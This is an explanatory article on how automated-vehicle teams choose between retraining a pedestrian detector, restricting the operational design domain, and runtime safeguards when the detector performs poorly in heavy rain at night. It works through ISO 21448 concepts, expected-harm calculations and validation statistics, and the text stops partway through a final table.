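# Choosing between retraining, operational design domain restriction and runtime safeguards for a weak slice

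## The decision and the terms it uses

An automated vehicle relies on a perception model, usually a trained neural network, to turn camera, lidar or radar data into a list of the objects around it. These models fail more often in some conditions than in others. For example, a pedestrian detector nearing release might find nearly everyone in the test set and meet its average target. An engineer who sorts the results by weather and time of day might then find that the detector misses far more pedestrians in heavy rain at night than in any other conditions. If the planned service includes rainy nights, the team has to choose between improving the model, keeping the vehicle off the road on such nights, adding equipment, and having the vehicle detect the problem and end automated driving.

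Operators face the same choice after release, over other problems as well as weather. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that the robotaxi company Waymo had filed two recalls with the American road safety regulator, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

Most of the terms used in this decision come from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the International Organization for Standardization's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers dangers that arise even when every part works as built. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and software faults. The terms may still change, since the second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2026), reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

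### The weak slice, a statistical finding

"Weak slice" is a term from machine learning. It means a describable subset of inputs on which a model performs clearly worse than it does overall. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, put this in a simple form. Give each pedestrian i in the test set D an error value eᵢ, which is 1 if the detector misses that pedestrian and 0 if it does not. The error rate of a slice S is then

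ē(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ eᵢ, summed over all i in S,

and S is weak if ē(S) lies well above ē(D), the rate for the whole set. How far above is a matter of choice; in most of their experiments the cut-off was one and a half times the overall rate.

A slice has to be describable because otherwise the weakest slice of any test set would be all its missed pedestrians, with an error rate of 100%, and engineers would learn nothing from it. "Heavy rain at night" is useful because an engineer can look it up in weather records, film more of it, or write it into an operating rule.

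Weak slices can be large. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a publicly available pedestrian detector on BDD100k, a driving dataset with many night scenes. The worst of the detector's five top-ranked slices contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of about 22%, compared with about 6% overall. They had excluded pedestrians who appear very small in the image, so the difficulty of detecting distant people does not fully explain the gap.

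Labelling is one of two things that can distort the measurement. A person or program has to decide which images belong to the slice, and wrong labels mix in images that don't. In a trial on portrait photographs, an image classifier failed to recognise 69% of the women wearing hats as persons, according to the dataset's own labels. When an automatic labeller picked out the hat-wearing women, the apparent error rate fell to 38%. A rain tag copied from a distant weather station could hide part of a weakness in the same way.

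The other is sample size, which is easy to overestimate. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tuned a lidar-based car detector in clear weather so that the share of false detections stayed under a set limit, then used the same setting in rain. When they counted every frame as an independent observation, the data showed the detector exceeding some of the limits in rain. When they counted whole recorded drives instead, they had too little data to draw a conclusion. Because frames from one drive resemble each other, a thousand frames from two rainy evenings are closer to two independent observations than to a thousand.

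A team also cannot guess its weak slices from common sense. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that fewer vehicles were detected in rain and that detection was least stable at night, as most people would expect. But the traffic-sign system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day, and did better in moderate rain than in clear weather. Its developers point to busier backgrounds and higher speeds by day. They also warn that human checkers have more trouble confirming distant signs in the dark, so the night figure may be too low. Even so, a team that assumed night was the problem would have worked on the wrong slice.

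### The triggering condition, a claim about cause

A weak slice shows where errors occur but not why. ISO 21448 uses two terms for causes that are easily confused. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in the system's specification or performance. For example, the specification may not require the detector to work in heavy rain, or the camera may be unable to resolve a dark figure through water. A triggering condition is something in the driving scene that activates the shortcoming and leads to a hazardous response. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the poor accuracy of the perception is the insufficiency.

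The standard uses the term "potential triggering condition" until someone has established the causal link, and Patel and Jung apply it to rain and to far distance in their study. This caution is justified because any of several other differences between the rainy and dry recordings could produce the weak slice, even if the rain itself has little effect. People out in heavy rain at night carry umbrellas and wear hoods, they may be crossing different streets, and the test fleet may have filmed them with a different camera.

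Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, show that a slice can score low for reasons other than the attribute that defines it. They trained a network on simulated street scenes and scored it on 24,424 pedestrians, each drawn from a small library of digital figures. The score was the overlap between the predicted and the true outline, from 0 to 1. Two of the figures did much worse than the rest. One scored 0.16 to 0.18 below the four best figures, mainly because it had mostly appeared in difficult places. When pedestrians were compared only with close matches in distance, visibility, size and position, that gap shrank to about 0.05 or less. The other weak figure kept its deficit under the same matching, at 0.22 to 0.24.

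The training set already held plenty of images of the first figure, and adding more would be ineffective. More images of the second could well help, since it had only half as many as the best-scoring figure. The method can match only on recorded attributes, which limits it more on street footage than in a simulator, where nearly everything is recorded.

For the rain case, the team can run the equivalent check by comparing pedestrians on wet and dry nights at the same distance, with similar clothing and a similar part of the body hidden. If the gap remains, the team can stage the same crossing on a test track with and without artificial rain; ISO includes the deliberate injection of potential triggering conditions among its test methods. Clothing is a particular concern. *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, in AASHTO Journal, summarises night tests of production emergency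 braking systems by the motoring organisation AAA, in which high-visibility clothing improved the results of some systems and made others lose the pedestrian completely.

The rest of the example assumes that the team has done this work and confirmed that heavy rain at night triggers the misses.

Hazardous behaviour is an action by the vehicle, in this case driving on towards a person in its path. A missed detection can contribute to hazardous behaviour but is not itself hazardous behaviour. One missed frame is usually harmless, because the vehicle can brake a little harder a moment later, but a long run of misses during the approach may leave no room to stop. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to operate. ISO adds that "designed" here means "specified". The ODD is therefore a written decision, and it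 can include conditions the system handles badly. The team's ODD includes rainy nights, although its detector does not perform well enough in them.

### From the sensor to the brakes

How much each remedy can help depends on where in the vehicle the shortcoming is. The sensor produces an image or a point cloud. The perception model draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a confidence score. Boxes that pass a filter go to the motion planner, which chooses a path and a speed, and the steering and brakes carry out the plan. ISO 21448 uses three stages (sense, plan and act), but it is useful here to separate the sensor from the perception model because a wet lens and a badly trained network need different repairs.

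A small experiment shows that some of a detector's failures in rain begin at the lens. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, ran an unmodified pedestrian detector on a car-mounted camera. It found the pedestrian in every frame in dry conditions, but in only 8.3% of frames in rain. With a curtain of air blowing the drops off the lens, it found the pedestrian in 41.6% of frames. The network was the same throughout, so at least part of the loss must have arisen before the image reached it. The test used one camera and 100 seconds of footage per condition, which is enough to show that the loss exists but far too little to predict how well the device would work across a fleet. Training can help a network use a smeared image better, but it cannot restore detail that the drops kept out of the image.

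In the opposite case, a person can easily make out the pedestrian in the image but the network cannot, typically because its training data contained few such scenes. More or better data has a fair chance of helping. Often both shortcomings are present. In *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Patel and Jung (2025) consider a lidar-equipped car on a country road in rain and fog and list two performance insufficiencies: the sensor degrades in such weather, and the model's training data included too little of it.

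A failure can also occur after detection. For example, if the detector reports the pedestrian with low confidence and the filter discards the report, the planner receives nothing. In the 2026 lidar study, settings strict enough to keep false detections within the limit after a change of conditions also discarded most of the correct ones. Adding a second camera might not help if it feeds the same filter. The car also needs more distance to stop on wet asphalt, however good its perception is. If that is what makes the crossing dangerous, the remedy is a lower speed or a different road. Measures that take the whole vehicle out of the condition depend less on where the fault lies, but a person or system still has to recognise the condition in time.

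### Known and hazardous

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers the resulting areas as follows.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The whole process aims to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. The rainy-night pedestrian scenario was in Area 3 until the engineer sorted the test results. It is now in Area 2, the only area this decision concerns. Because the scenario is known, the team can now test it on purpose. For unknown scenarios, the recommended methods are exploratory driving and long-term fleet testing.

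Whether a weak slice in Area 2 requires a change to the system depends on the acceptance criterion, the stated level of risk or evidence at which the remaining risk counts as tolerable. It therefore depends on how often the condition occurs and how much harm the misses would do. According to the clause-by-clause summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), every modification goes back into the specification and design, and the hazard analysis starts again from there. With a neural network, this is necessary because a retrained detector is a new detector and may have acquired weak slices that nobody has found yet.

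The model's developers cannot settle all of this alone. Patel and Jung note that ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers AI components that meet their safety requirements for only part of their input space. In that case, the developers must identify the limitation and report it to the people who build the surrounding system.

### Who is driving

The consequences of a detector failure depend on who is responsible for driving at that moment. ISO 21448 adopts the usual scale of automation levels from 0 to 5. In driver assistance (levels 1 and 2), the system may steer, brake or do both, but the driver watches the road throughout and must step in at once when needed. In conditional automation (level 3), the system drives and watches the road within its ODD, and a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over within an appropriate time. In driverless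 operation (levels 4 and 5), the system must also provide its own fallback, normally by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, that lowers the risk when the trip cannot continue.

A level 2 car in the rain can fall back on its driver, provided the driver is paying attention, but a robotaxi has only the fallback its developers have built or staffed. Level 5 has an unlimited ODD by definition, so a system that was not allowed to drive on rainy nights would be level 4.

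### The five options

ISO groups its own measures a little differently, but for a weak slice with a confirmed cause the choices come down to these:

- Improving the model: the team retrains the detector with more or better examples of pedestrians in heavy rain at night, or changes the network itself.
- ODD restriction: the team removes heavy rain at night from the conditions in which the system may operate, permanently or for a time.
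- A redundant channel: the team adds a second sensor or algorithm that can detect the same pedestrian by other means.
- A runtime monitor: the team adds a component that judges, while the vehicle is driving, whether the perception output is reliable.
- Fallback: the system gives up normal operation, and a driver takes over, a remote person helps, or the vehicle slows or stops.

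## How much risk a weak slice carries and where each option acts

Some of the five options change how often the vehicle drives in heavy rain at night, some change how well it detects people in those conditions, and some change what happens after it misses someone. To compare them, the team needs to estimate the harm the slice causes, using factors that match these changes.

### Expected harm as a product

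The expected number of pedestrian collisions in a year is a product of four quantities:

expected collisions = hours in the condition × conflicts per hour × chance of a miss in a conflict × chance of a collision given a miss

A conflict is an encounter in which a pedestrian is about to cross the vehicle's path and the vehicle has to respond. A miss means the detector has not reported the pedestrian by the time the vehicle should start braking. Not every miss ends in a collision, because the detector may report the pedestrian a moment later or the pedestrian may step back.

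A hypothetical robotaxi fleet drives 1,000,000 hours a year, 2% of them in heavy rain at night, the weak slice. It averages one pedestrian conflict every 20 hours, regardless of conditions. The detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in the slice and 1 in 10,000 elsewhere, and 1 miss in 10 ends in a collision.

| Per year | Heavy rain at night | All other driving |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 20,000 | 980,000 |
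| Conflicts | 1,000 | 49,000 |
| Misses | 10 | 4.9 |
| Collisions | 1.0 | 0.49 |

An hour in the slice is 100 times as dangerous as any other hour, entirely because of the higher miss rate, so the 2% of hours in the slice account for about two thirds of the risk.

ODD restriction reduces the hours driven in the slice. Retraining and a redundant channel reduce the chance of a miss. A runtime monitor and fallback together reduce the chance that a miss becomes a collision, for example by having already slowed the vehicle, but the detector still misses as many people as before. A tenfold cut in any one of these factors reduces the slice's collisions from 1.0 a year to 0.1. The options differ in how large a cut they can achieve and what it costs.

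Multiplying the collision rate by a fifth factor, the chance that a collision causes an injury of a given severity, gives the rate of such injuries. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) multiply factors in this way in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. Their framework supported the approval of BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of their simplified examples, a tree falls into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead about 6 times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacts and one in ten of these crashes causes severe injury, the rate is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, which they accept without any countermeasure.

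The same arithmetic can also convert an allowed risk into a required miss rate. In another example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, and a car that never reacted would cause 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour. If the developers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car may fail to react in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters. A team can do the same calculation for rainy nights once it has decided how much risk the slice may carry.

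### What counts as acceptable

That decision depends on the acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues list several principles that ISO 21448 names for justifying one. Under a positive risk balance, the system must cause less harm than human drivers. Under the French principle GAMAB, it must be at least as good as comparable systems already in use. Minimal endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population. The fourth principle requires developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

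*Risk Management Core* (2023) attributes the positive risk balance to Germany's ethics commission on automated driving. BMW's framework requires the system's injury rate, multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1, to stay below the human rate. The system must meet this requirement separately for light, severe and fatal injuries, so fewer light injuries cannot make up for more deaths.

The human rate depends on which driving the developers count. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) compares two regulations that take human driving as the baseline. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 ties the criterion to the system's own ODD, while UN Regulation 157 does not. If the team removes rainy nights from the ODD, human drivers probably crash less in the remaining conditions too, so a benchmark tied to the ODD falls along with the system's risk. Werling and colleagues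 say that narrowing the product's definition usually affects risk the most, but warn that it can also tighten the benchmark in this way.

A criterion also needs a test, and ISO calls the figure that the test has to reach a validation target. In the simplest version, the fleet drives without a collision for long enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is within the limit. The number of hours required is about 3 divided by the permitted rate per hour, so an illustrative limit of 2 pedestrian collisions per million hours requires 1.5 million hours. The example fleet meets this limit, at 1.49 per million hours, but would pass the test only about one time in nine because it would have about two collisions on average in that time.

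### How an average hides the slice

The fleet meets the limit of 2 collisions per million hours when averaged over all driving. In heavy rain at night, however, it has one collision per 20,000 hours, or 50 per million, which is 25 times the limit. The detector's average miss rate also looks low, at 14.9 pedestrians in 50,000 conflicts, or about 3 in 10,000.

ISO 21448 requires more than an acceptable average risk. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports that under the standard, the residual risk must be below the acceptance criterion and there must also be no known scenario that could expose particular road users to unreasonable risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly separates "global" criteria, which apply to all driving, from "scenario-based" ones.

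A limit for each scenario can still hide the slice if the rate is calculated over the wrong hours. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes limiting how often each type of scenario causes events of a given severity per hour of vehicle use. Rainy nights account for 1 collision per million hours of use, which passes the example limit, but 50 per million hours of heavy rain at night, which fails. The rate per hour of use shows how much the slice adds to society's total, while the rate per hour of heavy rain at night is closer to the danger to someone crossing the road in the rain and better fits ISO's wording about particular road users. A team could also divide rainy nights into narrower scenarios until each one passed, so a limit per scenario needs to be combined with a limit on the total.

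A single threshold can be too strict as well as too lax. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a driving model under sensor noise and found that one overall noise limit was needlessly conservative in four of six scenarios. It also points out that two disturbances with the same average error in the planned path can carry different risk if one causes severe failures more often.

A very rare slice can carry much of the risk if its collisions are severe. Suppose heavy rain at night took up only 0.1% of the fleet's hours. It would then cause 0.05 collisions a year, about a tenth of the number elsewhere. If half of those collisions were fatal, because the car struck people at speed without braking, and only 1 in 20 were fatal elsewhere, the slice and the rest of the driving would each account for 0.025 deaths a year. The slice would then account for half the expected deaths, but a team that ranked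 its slices by collisions would put it far down the list.

### Methods for quantifying a triggering condition

An annex to ISO 21448 gives a worked example that resembles the product above. It multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by three probabilities: that the situation can lead to harm, that nobody can control it, and that the injury is severe. Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, criticise it on three counts:

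- Each probability depends only on the step before it. The chance of a severe injury should depend on everything that led up to it, including the rain.
- The example follows one hazardous behaviour, although several may cause the same harm.
- It takes the three probabilities as known from field data, as if they did not depend on the system.

They propose an upper bound instead. For each known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E, the developer multiplies the probabilities along the chain, then adds up the results:

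P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(harm | E, B, T)

The vertical bar means "given". In the rain example, T is heavy rain at night, B is driving on without braking, and E is that behaviour coinciding with a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. This example is one term of the sum. The sum counts a collision twice if both rain and glare contributed to it, so it can overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. But the bound assumes that all harm comes from the listed combinations, so it cannot cover unknown scenarios.

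The third criticism matters most for exposure, meaning how often the vehicle meets the condition. Putze and colleagues use the example of ice falling from a truck. A system that can drive only behind another vehicle will spend more time behind trucks, so its design affects its exposure. A taxi fleet's exposure to rain may also depend on demand, because more people may order a taxi when it rains. If a city has heavy rain during 2% of all hours, the fleet could spend 3% of its operating hours in heavy rain.

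*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, introduced another method that is now in the same annex of the standard. It splits the rate of hazardous behaviour into how often the trigger occurs (the exposure) and how likely the behaviour is when it does (the miss rate). The team can estimate the exposure from fleet records and the miss rate from staged tests. If it has 97.5% confidence in an upper limit for each, it has at least 95% confidence in the product of the two limits, as Betschinske and colleagues explain. After retraining, the team has to measure the miss rate again but can keep the exposure estimate, provided the new version does not drive in different places or in a different way. It would have to repeat a road test of the whole vehicle from the start.

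de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, extend the calculation to injuries. They count how many times per hour a type of scenario appears in recorded driving, simulate the system's response to many variations of it, and multiply the exposure by the resulting crash and injury probabilities. Heavy rain and poor lighting are among the triggering conditions they would include in such a scenario.

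### How poorly the inputs are known

The main objection to all these methods is that they multiply poorly known numbers. De Gelder and colleagues noted that the draft of ISO 21448 expressed exposure, severity and controllability as probabilities without giving a method for estimating them. The usual alternative is expert judgement, but they cite an experiment in which experts' hazard ratings were unreliable.

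Exposure is the easier input to measure, though it still takes a lot of driving. *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) gives a formula for the uncertainty in an exposure estimate. If conflicts occur independently and a team has counted N of them, the standard error is the estimated rate divided by √N. A team with 400 recorded hours of heavy rain at night would expect 20 conflicts, which gives a standard error of about 22%. The real error is probably larger, because hours from the same storm resemble each other.

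Test datasets are a poor guide to exposure. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) proposes weighting each slice by severity, exposure, difficulty of detection and the danger of relying too much on good average results. Engineers then inspect the highest-scoring images first. In the trial, only 2 of 1,000 street images counted as night scenes, which reflects how the images were collected more than how often cars drive in the dark. Glare received a lower weight partly because it was rare in the same images.

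In the trial's headline result, 98.5% of 200 images chosen by risk score showed a missed pedestrian in a risk slice, compared with 34% of 200 chosen at random. This comparison also needs careful interpretation, because only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any risk slice, so a random selection was unlikely to score much above 37%. The risk-based selection still contained just two night images because so few had been collected. Hüger's rule of publishing the result and stating which slices have too little data to support it is sound here.

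The miss rate is harder to estimate than exposure. If the true rate is 1 in 100, the 20 conflicts above would most likely include no misses, and dividing misses by conflicts would give zero. Werling and colleagues instead add 1 to the failures and 2 to the trials, which gives 1/22, or 4.5%. This estimate avoids a false zero but is more than four times the true rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100, the team would need about 300 conflicts without a miss. At 0.05 conflicts per hour, that would take 6,000 hours of driving in heavy rain at night, or 300,000 hours of ordinary fleet driving. This is why BMW's framework re-enacts rare scenarios on a test track.

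The factors can also depend on one another. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, so Werling and colleagues warn that treating the two distances as independent may underestimate the risk. The baseline has this weakness because it assumes 1 collision per 10 misses in both wet and dry conditions, which is probably too low for wet roads.

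Better measurement cannot remove every gap. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) separates randomness and lack of knowledge from complete ignorance, where nobody has thought of the relevant condition. Adee's case study of missed vehicles in lidar data began with a model covering occlusion, reflections, vehicles cut off at the edge of view, and weather, then identified traffic density as another triggering condition.

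### Bounds, sensitivity analysis and conservative assumptions

Poor inputs may still be good enough for a decision. The simplest check is to replace each figure with a plausible low or high value and see whether the conclusion changes. The low and high values used here are illustrative, as are the baseline figures.

| Change to the baseline | Slice, collisions per year | Elsewhere | Slice's share |
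|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.49 | 67% |
| Slice is 1% of hours | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Slice is 4% of hours | 2.0 | 0.48 | 81% |
| Half as many conflicts per hour in the slice | 0.5 | 0.49 | 51% |
| Miss rate in the slice 1 in 300 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 40% |
| Miss rate in the slice 1 in 30 | 3.3 | 0.49 | 87% |
| 1 collision per 5 misses in the slice | 2.0 | 0.49 | 80% |

The slice causes 0.08 collisions a year, or 14% of the total, if all the low values hold, and 13 a year, or 97%, if all the high values hold. Rainy nights may therefore not carry most of the risk. But even with all the low values, an hour of heavy rain at night is about 17 times as dangerous as an hour elsewhere. A team could act on that now if its risk limit applies to each hour in the condition, but would need better data first if the limit applies to the fleet average.

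The table also shows which data to collect. Across these ranges, the miss rate affects the result most, so a night of staged crossings on a wet test track is more useful than another year of weather records. De Gelder and Op den Camp formalize this by combining the uncertainty from exposure, the limited number of recorded scenarios and the limited number of simulations. A team can then calculate how much more exposure data and how many more scenarios and simulations it needs. They add that a reliable estimate would need much more data than they had in their case study.

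Sensitivity analysis can also help identify a remedy. In BMW's example of the partly blocked lane, the simulated rate of severe or fatal injuries was 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about seven times the limit for all driving. The car's own speed explained most of the risk, and more accurate braking control would have made little difference. The developers limited how much faster the car could go than the traffic in the next lane, because congestion there pushed other vehicles into its path. They did not want to lower the top speed because that would have made the function available far less often.

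The team can also choose pessimistic values wherever data are missing. This is reasonable, but which value is pessimistic depends on the question. A high collision count is cautious for the automated system, but not for the human drivers it has to beat, because there it raises the limit the system must stay under. Similarly, an inflated miss rate for the present detector is cautious when the team is deciding whether to keep driving in the rain, but it exaggerates the improvement when the team is deciding whether retraining has worked.

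In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that conclusions drawn from such records could be dangerously optimistic, even when an assessor used the records in a deliberately cautious way. A fleet operator can avoid this with little effort by recording the type of each failure from the start, along with the weather and the time of day.

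## Improving the model

Retraining is attractive because, if it works, the fleet can keep operating on rainy nights with its existing equipment. In the example fleet, the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in conflicts during heavy rain at night, which leads to about one collision a year. If the team reached a target miss rate of 0.2%, collisions in this slice would fall from 1.0 to 0.2 a year, and the fleet's total would fall from 1.49 to 0.69.

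### What counts as an improvement

A detector has improved on the slice if it misses fewer pedestrians there without raising more false alarms. False alarms matter because a team can quickly reduce misses by lowering the confidence threshold for detections, which leaves the network unchanged and makes the car brake more often for spray and reflections.

Gannamaneni and colleagues write that developers can act on a weak slice by gathering more data and retraining, or by giving the existing examples more weight. Reweighting needs no new recordings. Training reduces a network's average error over all its examples, so if rainy-night pedestrians make up 2% of the examples, they have roughly 2% of the influence. Counting each of them ten times raises their share to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.98), or about 17%, and lowers the share of all other pedestrians from 98% to 83%. However, the network still trains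 on the same few people in the rain.

The team can also create synthetic rain data by rendering scenes in a simulator or adding drops and glare to dry recordings. Synthetic data comes with exact labels and in any quantity, but the rain may not look enough like real rain. Another option is to change the network's architecture. For example, a network that combines several frames may find a person who is hidden by a drop in only one of them, but it needs more computing time in the car.

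Sometimes a slice is weak because its labels are wrong. If annotators missed dim figures in the training images, training penalised the network for detecting them, and relabelling may help more than adding new footage.

Changes to the requirements deserve more suspicion. Adding heavy rain to the specification is useful because it obliges the developers to test for it. But if a team stopped counting pedestrians more than 40 metres away, its score would improve while people crossing the road stayed in the same danger. That change is legitimate only if the car also drives slowly enough to stop within 40 metres.

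### The premises of the argument

Whichever of these methods the team chooses, the argument for relying on it has five premises:

1. The sensor signal contains the information needed to find the pedestrian.
2. The model can learn to use that information from data the team can obtain.
3. The gain carries over from the test set to the road.
4. Nothing else gets worse by enough to cancel the gain.
5. The team can demonstrate the gain.

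### Errors that more data cannot remove

Reducible (epistemic) error comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and more or better data can lower it. Irreducible (aleatoric) error occurs when the network never receives the information it needs. If a drop on the lens completely covers a pedestrian, for example, the image is the same whether or not anyone is there. A detector could avoid missing such pedestrians only by reporting one behind every large drop, which would make the car repeatedly stop for pedestrians who aren't there.

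Let b be the share of rainy-night pedestrians who leave no usable trace in the camera's images, and r the miss rate among the rest. If the detector misses everyone in the first group, its overall miss rate is

m = b + (1 − b) · r

Training can lower r but not b, so the team can reach 0.2% only if b is at most 0.2%. That means a blinded camera can account for at most 2 of the present 10 misses per 1,000 conflicts. If it accounts for 4, even a perfect network would miss 0.4% of pedestrians, and the slice would still cause 0.4 collisions a year.

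The team can estimate b by having people review the images of missed pedestrians and counting how often they cannot find the pedestrian. This test is rough, since a network may detect faint patterns that people overlook, and people may guess from context. The sample is also small. If reviewers cannot find the pedestrian in 4 of 10 images, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the team would want to stage crossings to collect more misses.

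A learning curve is a second check. The team trains the detector on a quarter, then half, then all of its rainy-night data and measures the miss rate each time. Suppose the results are 4%, 2% and 1%. Each doubling of the data halves the miss rate, and if the trend holds, five times the present data would bring it to 0.2%. If the results are instead 2.2%, 1.4% and 1%, the first doubling removed 0.8 percentage points and the second removed 0.4. If further doublings remove 0.2, then 0.1 and so on, the curve flattens at 0.6%, and the team will never reach its target by collecting more of the same data. Retraining is a sensible plan only in the first case, even though the present detector has the same miss rate in both.

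A network that is too small or trained on bad labels can also produce a flat curve, so a flat curve does not prove that the camera is the cause. The team should compare the curve with the image review before it stops trying to improve the model.

The irreducible error, b, depends on the sensor and its condition, as the air-curtain experiment by Sabry and colleagues showed. If b is too high, the team needs a cleaner lens or an additional sensor.

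### Learning from obtainable data

The example fleet spends 20,000 hours a year in heavy rain at night, so it can easily record ordinary pedestrians in those conditions. Examples of pedestrians its detector misses are much harder to collect. Only about ten a year involve a conflict, and the detector's log has no entry for a pedestrian it missed. The team has to find them another way, such as by searching lidar data or having someone review every hard braking event.

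If the team labels the new recordings automatically with the current detector, the people it misses enter the training set as background, and retraining then reinforces the original fault.

More data alone may not help either. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila's simulated figure scored low despite plentiful training images. The team needs to know how the missed pedestrians differ from the detected ones. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that some tools for finding weak slices group images by a network's internal features instead of by attributes a person can name, so developers may not know what to collect. Even a slice that people can describe, such as heavy rain at night, may be too broad. If most of the missed pedestrians are under dark umbrellas, a few nights of filming people with umbrellas could help more than a season of general rain footage.

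### From the test set to the road

A model can do well on one set of images and worse on another that seems to require the same skill. Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP, a general-purpose network that matches images with text, to label people's attributes. It did very well on attributes such as age in portrait photographs, but worse on pedestrians in street scenes, where poses were more complex, the light was poorer and other objects hid parts of the body. Gannamaneni and colleagues also warn that images made by generative networks may introduce biases because they differ from real ones. Their warning is about test images, but it applies at least as much to training images. A detector trained on artificial rain may learn to recognise people in those images without getting better at recognising them in real rain.

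The team should measure the gain from retraining using recordings of real rainy nights that were kept out of training. It should split its recordings into training and test sets by night, because two frames taken a second apart are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network can score well by memorizing training images.

Researchers usually report a detector's gains in average precision, which combines misses and false alarms across every object in every image, so the team cannot convert a gain directly into fewer missed conflicts. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in half of all frames, and the car has ten frames to notice the person. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the person in all ten frames in only about one in 1,000 conflicts. If the misses occurred because the same drop covered the person throughout, it would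 miss all ten frames in half of conflicts. A retrained network that fixes scattered misses may score much better on a benchmark and still miss the same people for the whole approach.

### Side effects elsewhere

A network uses the same weights for every scene, so retraining it for rainy nights can also change its output on dry afternoons. Developers limit this by keeping the old examples in the training data. Retraining can also affect later processing steps. For example, the new network may give some daytime pedestrians a confidence of 0.55 where the old one gave 0.65, and a filter that removes detections below 0.6 will then discard them.

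Small losses outside the slice matter because the fleet has 49 times as many conflicts there.

| Miss rate in the slice | Miss rate elsewhere | Collisions in the slice | Collisions elsewhere | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (present detector) | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 1.49 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 0.2% | 2 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| 0.2% | 2.6 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.27 | 1.47 |

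Reaching the target prevents 8 misses a year in the rain. If the miss rate in the 49,000 other conflicts rose from 1 to about 2.6 per 10,000, the 8 extra misses would cancel that gain. Few people would notice such a change on an ordinary test report, where the detection rate outside the slice would fall from 99.99% to 99.97%.

Fleet driving would only slowly reveal a rise in misses outside the slice. In a year, the old miss rate would produce about 5 such misses, and a rate high enough to cancel the gain from retraining would produce about 13. If the team treated ten or more misses as an alarm, it would catch a rise of that size about five times in six, but only after a year of extra danger. Running the old and new detectors over the same stored recordings is faster and puts nobody at risk. The team can then look at the pedestrians whom only one detector found.

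The team should compare the new detector with the old one on each slice as well as overall. With 50 slices and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, two or three will seem to have got worse by chance. The team then has to retest those slices on fresh data, because if it dismisses them all as chance, it may release a detector with a new weak slice.

### How much proof the gain needs

Suppose the retrained detector really does miss 0.2% of pedestrians in heavy rain at night. The chance that it gets through n independent conflicts without a miss is 0.998ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.2%, the team needs a clean run so long that a detector at that rate would manage it at most 5% of the time:

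0.998ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 ≈ 1,497

The fleet encounters about 1,000 conflicts a year in the slice, so this takes a year and a half. The same calculation for other rates shows how quickly the burden grows.

| Miss rate to demonstrate | Conflicts without a miss | Fleet time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (present rate) | about 300 | about 4 months |
| 0.5% | about 600 | about 7 months |
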